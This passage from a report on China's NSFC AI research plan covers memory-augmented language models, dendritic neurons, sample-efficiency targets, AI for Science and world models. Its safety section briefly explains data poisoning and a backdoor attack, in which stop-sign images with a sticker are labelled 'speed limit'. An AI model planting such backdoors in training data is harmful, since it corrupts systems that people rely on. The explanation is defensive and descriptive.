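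The plan had already funded an early version of this idea under grant 92270001, which also supported the work on loss spikes. In *Memory³*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) start from the waste in ordinary models. They estimate that writing one token takes at most 10⁴ bits of knowledge, but a model with 10 billion parameters runs all of its weights, which hold at least 10⁹ bits, about 100,000 times more knowledge than it needs.

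They treat the choice of where to keep a fact as a problem of cost. If the model will use the fact n times, the total is

cost of writing + n × cost of reading.

Storing a fact as plain text takes no computation, but the model has to process the text every time it uses the fact. Storing the fact in the model's weights takes a lot of computation during training but little at each use. *Memory³* adds a format in between. Before deployment, the model processes about 110 million short passages and saves part of what its attention layers compute for each. For every 64 tokens of text, a search program then fetches the saved results for five relevant passages, and the attention layers use them as if the model had just processed those passages. Yang and colleagues calculate that this format takes the least total computation for a fact that the model will use between about 0.5 and 13,400 times.

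Their model has 2.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. It averaged 63.3 on seven benchmarks with its memory and 60.8 without it. More than 40% of that gain came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, while the score on school mathematics rose by only 1.5 points. This was a limited test of the memory, however. The team planned to train with it on 4 trillion tokens but had to stop at about 120 billion because the loss kept diverging.

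Yang and colleagues also give interpretability as a motive. Each saved memory corresponds to a readable passage, so a person could see which passages the model consulted. They left this for future work. Even then, a list of passages would not explain how the model used them.

Two papers from 2026 test the separation at a larger scale. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters a huge table. The last few tokens determine which rows the model looks up, and a gate reduces the rows' influence if they do not fit the context. The model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, than a model of the same size that needed the same computation.

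The memory helped reasoning more than knowledge because, Cheng and colleagues explain, a Transformer normally uses its early layers to recognize names and stock phrases, and the table frees those layers for other work. In smaller trials, they also varied the share of spare parameters (those not active for a given token) that went to the table. The best share was 20–25%, and models with much more memory did worse. Some separation of memory from computation therefore helped, but the best design still used most of the spare parameters for computation.

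Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, instead trained the memory as a separate network. Both networks predict the next token, and the final probability is a weighted average,

p = (1 − α)p_base + αp_memory.

A base model with 410 million parameters scored 29.9 on average across 17 benchmarks. Adding a memory of 6.9 billion parameters raised this to 37.3, slightly more than an ordinary model with 12 billion parameters scored. But the memory began as a finished language model of 6.9 billion parameters, which scores 36.3 by itself, so most of the improvement may come from attaching a large model to a small one. A better-controlled test on biology tasks gives stronger evidence that the memory itself helps. A memory raised one model's score from 5.4 to 23.2, while attaching an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, raised it only to 13.0.

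Wei and colleagues acknowledge a different NSFC grant, so the idea has spread beyond the plan. Their largest memory falls just short of the 2025 project's minimum size and well short of its trillion tokens. *Memory³* and these later results make cheaper, more capable models plausible, but none measures whether people understand such models any better.

### Neurons with branches

NSFC's brain-inspired directions start from a simplification in artificial neurons, which add up all their inputs before a single non-linear step. Biological neurons receive inputs on branches called dendrites, which can combine signals non-linearly before they reach the cell body.

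The difference shows in a small task: respond if exactly one of two inputs x and y is on. No single ordinary unit of the ReLU kind can do this. A neuron with two branches can compute

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x),

which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.

The topic began as a cultivation direction in 2023 and became a key support direction in 2024, when NSFC asked for at least three types of biological neuron and three dendritic functions. NSFC added energy efficiency in 2025 and dropped the topic in 2026. The formula above suggests that the approach is hard to justify by what it can compute, since three ordinary units in two layers compute the same thing. To be worth using, dendritic neurons would have to save energy or parameters, or be easier to interpret. NSFC also asked for better explainability but, as before, gave no way to measure it.

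### Ten thousand times fewer samples

The plan's boldest number is the target that NSFC set in 2022, of matching existing accuracy with 10,000 times fewer samples.

ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Cutting that by a factor of 10,000 would leave 128 pictures, so most categories would have none. Under a scaling law in which the data-dependent part of the error shrinks as 1/D^0.3, the same cut in the data D would make that part about 16 times larger. Better training alone is unlikely to make up for this. The missing information has to come from rules that people supply or from other data.

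NSFC increasingly chose to use data other than labelled examples. By 2024 it wanted a large model that could take on new tasks with few or no examples. It required the team to collect at least 100 times as much unlabelled or imperfectly labelled data as labelled data. Such a model may need very few samples for each new task, but only because it has already been trained on an enormous number. NSFC never said whether those earlier data count, so it is unclear whether this approach meets the 2022 target.

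The choice has critics in China. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, told the newspaper *China Science Daily* (2026) that no single model can do everything. He thinks industry has a somewhat superstitious faith in large models and wastes computing power by using them for tasks that small ones could handle.

### Where the safety research went

In its first three years the plan also funded protection against people who misuse or attack AI. The 2022 cultivation direction on safe and reliable AI covered adversarial samples, data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning corrupts some training examples so that the model learns badly. To plant a backdoor, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the training set and label them "speed limit". The model then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but fails on stop signs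 with the sticker.

In 2022, NSFC made privacy a separate research direction, as a key support project. It wanted methods for training networks on encrypted data, and for publishing data in a way that meets the anonymization rules in China's Personal Information Protection Law while reducing a model's accuracy by no more than 1%. In 2023, it grouped attacks and backdoors under privacy. In 2024, it broadened the heading to "safety problems of AI" and added methods for rating the fairness and reliability of large models.

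The 2025 and 2026 guides have no direction on any of this, though some related work remains in other projects. In 2025, NSFC hoped that logic would make AI systems more reliable, and the 2026 project on simulated worlds includes risk limits and safe decisions for robots. But these concern mistakes, not attackers or data privacy.

NSFC gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that it was cutting back cultivation grants, which had funded most of the safety research. The number of cultivation directions fell from 11 in 2024 to five in 2025 and none in 2026. NSFC also dropped the directions on graph neural networks and quantum machine learning at the same time, so it does not seem to have singled out safety. Still, it kept other subjects by moving them into larger projects, and it did not do that for attacks or privacy.

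None of the plan's research directions, in any year, concerns the part of AI safety that deals with systems pursuing the wrong goals or deceiving their users. Researchers elsewhere use "alignment" for making AI systems act on people's intentions and values, but the guides use it only for matching different kinds of data. In 2026, for example, NSFC wants a model that aligns images of tissue with molecular tests and written diagnoses. NSFC's interest in explainability also differs from that of Barez and colleagues, who study the inside of models largely in the hope of detecting wrong goals and deception. They add that the link between understanding a model and making it safer remains largely untested.

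The plan is only one of NSFC's programmes, so the foundation may also fund work that the plan leaves out. In 2020, for example, NSFC began funding a group led by Zhou on machine learning in open, changing environments. According to *China Science Daily*, this was the first "innovative research group" that NSFC funded after giving AI its own subject code in 2018. The group works on small samples, shifting data, constant updating and interaction with people and surroundings.

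Part of the group's work concerns how quickly a model can adapt to a changing world. The usual measure is dynamic regret, the model's total error minus the total error of the best possible choice at every moment. If regret grows in proportion to time, the average per round never falls. With square-root growth, regret after 10,000 rounds is on the order of 100, or 0.01 per round, and the average keeps falling. No method can guarantee this if the world changes too fast, so the theory has to relate regret to the amount of change. The newspaper credits the group with an optimal method for limiting dynamic regret and with ways to recognize categories absent from the training data.

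This research addresses distribution shift, which is now the plan's main concern about robustness, but it does not make up for the missing work on attackers, who choose their changes to do the most harm. Zhou names the group's next two aims as trustworthy AI and a system that would let many models work together without revealing their training data. The second aim is close to the privacy research that the plan has dropped.

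## Why does so much of the plan concern science and physical law?

Under the plan, researchers are to use AI on hard scientific problems, and the laws of physics are to supply many of the rules that NSFC wants to combine with learning. In the third core scientific question, NSFC asks for new physical models and algorithms, open libraries of scientific data, knowledge, models and code, and demonstrations of new AI methods solving complex scientific problems.

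The guides give no reasons for this emphasis, but government advisers did in an interview by Xinhua (2023) on 27 March 2023, four days before the date of the plan's 2023 guide. That month, the Ministry of Science and Technology and NSFC launched a national programme called AI for Science (人工智能驱动的科学研究). The core question was already in the 2022 guide, so it did not originate with the programme, but the advisers' arguments apply to both.

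E Weinan, a mathematician at Peking University, pointed out that machine learning can represent problems with very many variables. For example, benzene has 42 electrons with three coordinates each, so a full quantum description is a function of 126 variables. Representing it on a grid with 10 points per axis would take 10¹²⁶ values, and this method is already infeasible for 20 variables. If a neural network can represent such a function, researchers can start from the basic equation instead of a crude approximation.

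E Weinan also argued that fields such as materials and drug research share a limited set of physical models and experimental methods, so common platforms could replace separate "workshops". This helps explain why NSFC wants databases as well as discoveries. In 2024 it asked one team for at least a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of high-quality data from at least eight disciplines.

Xu Bo, who headed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, warned that researchers have to build in knowledge of each science rather than simply copy methods from vision and language. A picture with one wrong pixel is still good, for instance, but replacing the oxygen atom in water with sulphur gives a poisonous gas.

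The programme covers fields from mathematics and astronomy to drug discovery and plant and animal breeding, according to Li's *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (2023). The ministry also promised a national platform for computing power. It still funds this kind of work, including a Xiamen University project on AI agents for science that began in January 2026, according to FJSEN's *XMU Leads National AI Mega-Project to Build World-Class Embodied Scientific Intelligence Platform* (2026).

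### A law that replaces labels

Quantum chemistry offers the cleanest case of physical law as a rule. A molecule has a series of possible energies, E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, and chemists mostly want the lowest, E₀. Its electrons are described by a wavefunction, which gives the probability of finding them in each arrangement. Any trial wavefunction is a mixture of the true ones, with shares p₀, p₁, p₂… that add up to 1. Its average energy is

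E = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … ≥ E₀,

because an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. A bad guess therefore gives an energy that is too high, never too low. A program can train a network by lowering the energy, and nobody has to supply the right answer.

For hydrogen, take the trial function e^(−αr), where r is the electron's distance from the nucleus and α sets how closely the electron stays to it. In atomic units, the energy of motion is α²/2 and the energy of attraction is −α, so

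E = α²/2 − α.

At α = 0.8, the energy is −0.48. The slope is α − 1 = −0.2, so a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 moves α to 0.9 and lowers the energy to −0.495. Further steps approach α = 1, where the energy equals the true value of −0.5.

For larger molecules, a neural network replaces e^(−αr), and the program estimates the energy by sampling electron positions. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to molecules of up to 12 atoms. The best estimates were within 1 kilojoule per mole of the reference values, about a quarter of the error that chemists usually accept. For benzene, quadrupling the number of parameters roughly halved the error.

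Xu Bo's warning fits this result. The idea of scaling up came from language models, but larger networks had rarely brought proportional gains in quantum chemistry, because training got stuck. The team first had to design a training method based on how quantum states evolve.

The best estimates are extrapolated and can fall below the true energy, so they lack the guarantee that makes the method attractive. With an exact wavefunction, the program would calculate the same energy at every sampled position, so the variance would be zero. Jiang and colleagues therefore plot energy against variance for networks of increasing size and extend the line to zero variance. In the hydrogen example, the variance is α²(1 − α)², or 0.0256 at α = 0.8 and 0.0081 at α = 0.9. A straight line through those two points reaches zero variance at an energy of about −0.502, which is below the true energy.

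Extrapolated values therefore need an outside check. For a rearrangement of the small molecule cyclobutadiene, earlier theories had put the energy barrier between 3 and 20 kilocalories per mole. Jiang and colleagues calculated 9.2. The best results from two other theoretical methods agreed to within 0.3, and the team's refined estimate from experimental data was 9.9.

The plan probably paid for part of this work. The paper acknowledges NSFC grant 92470123, whose number follows the same pattern as the plan's grant 92270001, except that the year appears to be 2024 instead of 2022. However, many of the researchers work at ByteDance, so the result does not show what NSFC funding can achieve alone.

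### A law that corrects the output

In 2026 NSFC also invited work on generative models that strictly satisfy conservation laws. Suppose a model generates the distribution of 1 kilogram of gas among four equal parts of a sealed tank, and its numbers are 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.21. They add up to 1.04, so the model has created 40 grams of gas from nothing. With n parts, a generated total S and a true total M, the correction is

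x_new = x − (S − M)/n.

Here the correction subtracts 0.01 from each part, leaving 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20. It has the smallest sum of squared changes of all corrections that make the total exact. But it would make a part containing 0.005 kilograms negative, which would break a different law. Dividing every number by 1.04 avoids that.

NSFC wants the constraints to hold during generation too. A diffusion model starts from random noise and changes it in many small steps. If the total amount of gas is right at the start and the program subtracts the average change at each step, the remaining changes add up to zero and the total stays right throughout.

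Even an exact constraint excludes only some errors. Fractions of the gas equal to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 also add up to 1, but gas at rest would never stay concentrated in one corner.

### From equations to engines

The scientific directions began with calculation in 2022, when NSFC asked for AI methods for differential equations, molecular simulation and combustion, including unstable combustion in aircraft engines. In 2023 it added a target that a laboratory could test, requiring a team to design and make at least three new medical proteins and cut the time for conventional experiments by at least half. In 2024 it gave preference to AI for Science projects that joined theory and experiment in a closed loop.

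In 2025 NSFC moved further into biology, where the governing laws are much less complete. It asked for "virtual cells", computer models that predict how a cell, such as yeast, responds to a disturbance. It also asked for an explainable model that diagnoses rare diseases from genes and symptoms. Another team had to develop two or three metal structural materials and verify them in engineering trials.

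Several of the 2026 directions concern finished designs. One is for stellarators, fusion devices that confine hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. Their coils have complicated shapes, and testing each candidate requires a slow simulation. NSFC wants a database of at least 100,000 plasma states and coil designs, a generative model that proposes good starting points, and a network that quickly estimates each design's performance. Another 2026 project is the pathology model described earlier.

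The change is clearest in engines because they appear at both ends of the period. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) fits the 2022 direction. It describes a simulation of methane burning in oxygen at very high pressure, as in a rocket engine. The program divides space into small cells. A conventional solver calculates how the fluid moves, while one neural network supplies the reaction rates in each cell and another supplies properties such as density and viscosity.

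On a standard test flow, the program handled 618 billion cells on China's Sunway supercomputer. The team also simulated a complete rocket engine with 127 injectors, using about 21 billion cells. But the performance tests ran for only 100 time steps. At the 10-nanosecond step given for the test flow, that is one microsecond, which is far too short to show whether an engine burns steadily. The tests therefore mainly demonstrate the program's speed and the size of the simulations it can run. The paper lists two NSFC grants, 92270203 and 92270206, which probably belong to the plan because their first five digits match those of the plan's grant 92270001.

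By 2026 NSFC was requiring one team to build an engineering model with at least 10 billion parameters, connect AI agents for design, analysis and manufacture, and produce at least three prototype engines with different levels of thrust. As with the pathology model, the budget makes sense only if the team's partner, here an engine manufacturer, is already doing most of the work.

### A simulated world with physical rules

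The 2026 project on world models applies physical law to robots. A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to an action. A robot can use one to predict what will happen if it pushes a cup, before touching it. NSFC prepared for this in 2025 with smaller projects on realistic simulated scenes and physical common sense. Other Chinese institutes are also working on world models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, unveiled Physis-v0.1 in June 2026 (CGTN, 2026).

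NSFC wants an interactive video model with parameters on the order of 10 billion. It must represent continuous motion, sudden events and the meaning of a scene together, show the scene from several viewpoints, and include several agents acting at once. Collisions, movement and flow must be explicit parts of the model that a user can control. The team must also create a benchmark for physical consistency. Three targets have numbers:

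- The model must generate at least 180 seconds of continuous video.
- It may violate key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy and the rules of collisions, at most 5% of the time.
- Robots or other agents that use it must succeed at least 85% of the time on at least three kinds of task, such as handling objects, navigating and working together.

The 5% limit could be easy or very hard to meet, because NSFC does not say what to count. If 5% of frames may be wrong, a three-minute video can contain nine seconds of impossible events. If instead 5% of complete videos may contain a violation, the model can make errors in only about 0.03% of seconds. Violations are hard to count under either definition. For example, a rolling ball slows down because friction turns its energy into heat, which the video does not show, so a program cannot just check whether the visible motion conserves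 energy.

The difficulty of the 85% target depends just as much on the choice of tasks. Picking up a block from an empty table and threading a needle both count as handling objects. NSFC also does not specify whether the tests must use physical robots.

The hardest part of the project is probably adapting to distribution shift. A cleaning robot may meet wet floors too rarely to learn from experience, but a world model could generate thousands of them for practice. This helps only if the model correctly predicts how the robot will slip, which it may not do if its training videos contained few wet floors. Physical law can fill part of this gap because gravity and the basic laws of motion are the same on every floor. Friction varies, so the model still has to measure it or infer it from what the robot does.

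NSFC asks for models that diagnose and improve themselves, estimate their own uncertainty and limit risk when planning. For example, a robot that detects that a floor is unfamiliar can slow down before it knows how slippery the floor is.

### Does physics make AI easier to explain?

Obeying a physical law does not make a network understandable. In the engine simulation, the network that predicts reaction rates takes 20 numbers and returns 17, one for each chemical species. It has about 19 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes that Guo and colleagues give. Even if a programmer forced the 17 rates to add up to zero, as conservation of mass requires, an engineer would still not know why the network predicts a particular rate.

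The engineer can, however, run the slow conventional calculation for a few cells and compare the results. Stellarator designers can check a generative model's proposal in the same way. As in theorem proving, the check is independent of the network, but a simulation relies on approximations and cannot give the certainty of a proof.

This advantage is weaker in the plan's work on biology and medicine. No known equation predicts everything a yeast cell will do after losing a gene, so a virtual cell has to be checked against experiments, each of which tests only some conditions. A model's reading of a tissue slide is often compared with the judgement of pathologists, who can disagree.

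Science makes AI itself more explainable when the result is something that a scientist can read. For its 2025 materials project, NSFC suggested symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. Metallurgists already know one such formula for the strength of many metals,

strength = a + b/√d,

where d is the average size of the crystal grains and a and b depend on the metal. Anyone can see from it that grains a quarter of the size double the second term. The formula fails for extremely small grains, but a metallurgist can find that limit by testing it directly. Few problems in the plan are likely to have such a short answer, and a cell with thousands of interacting genes is among the least likely.
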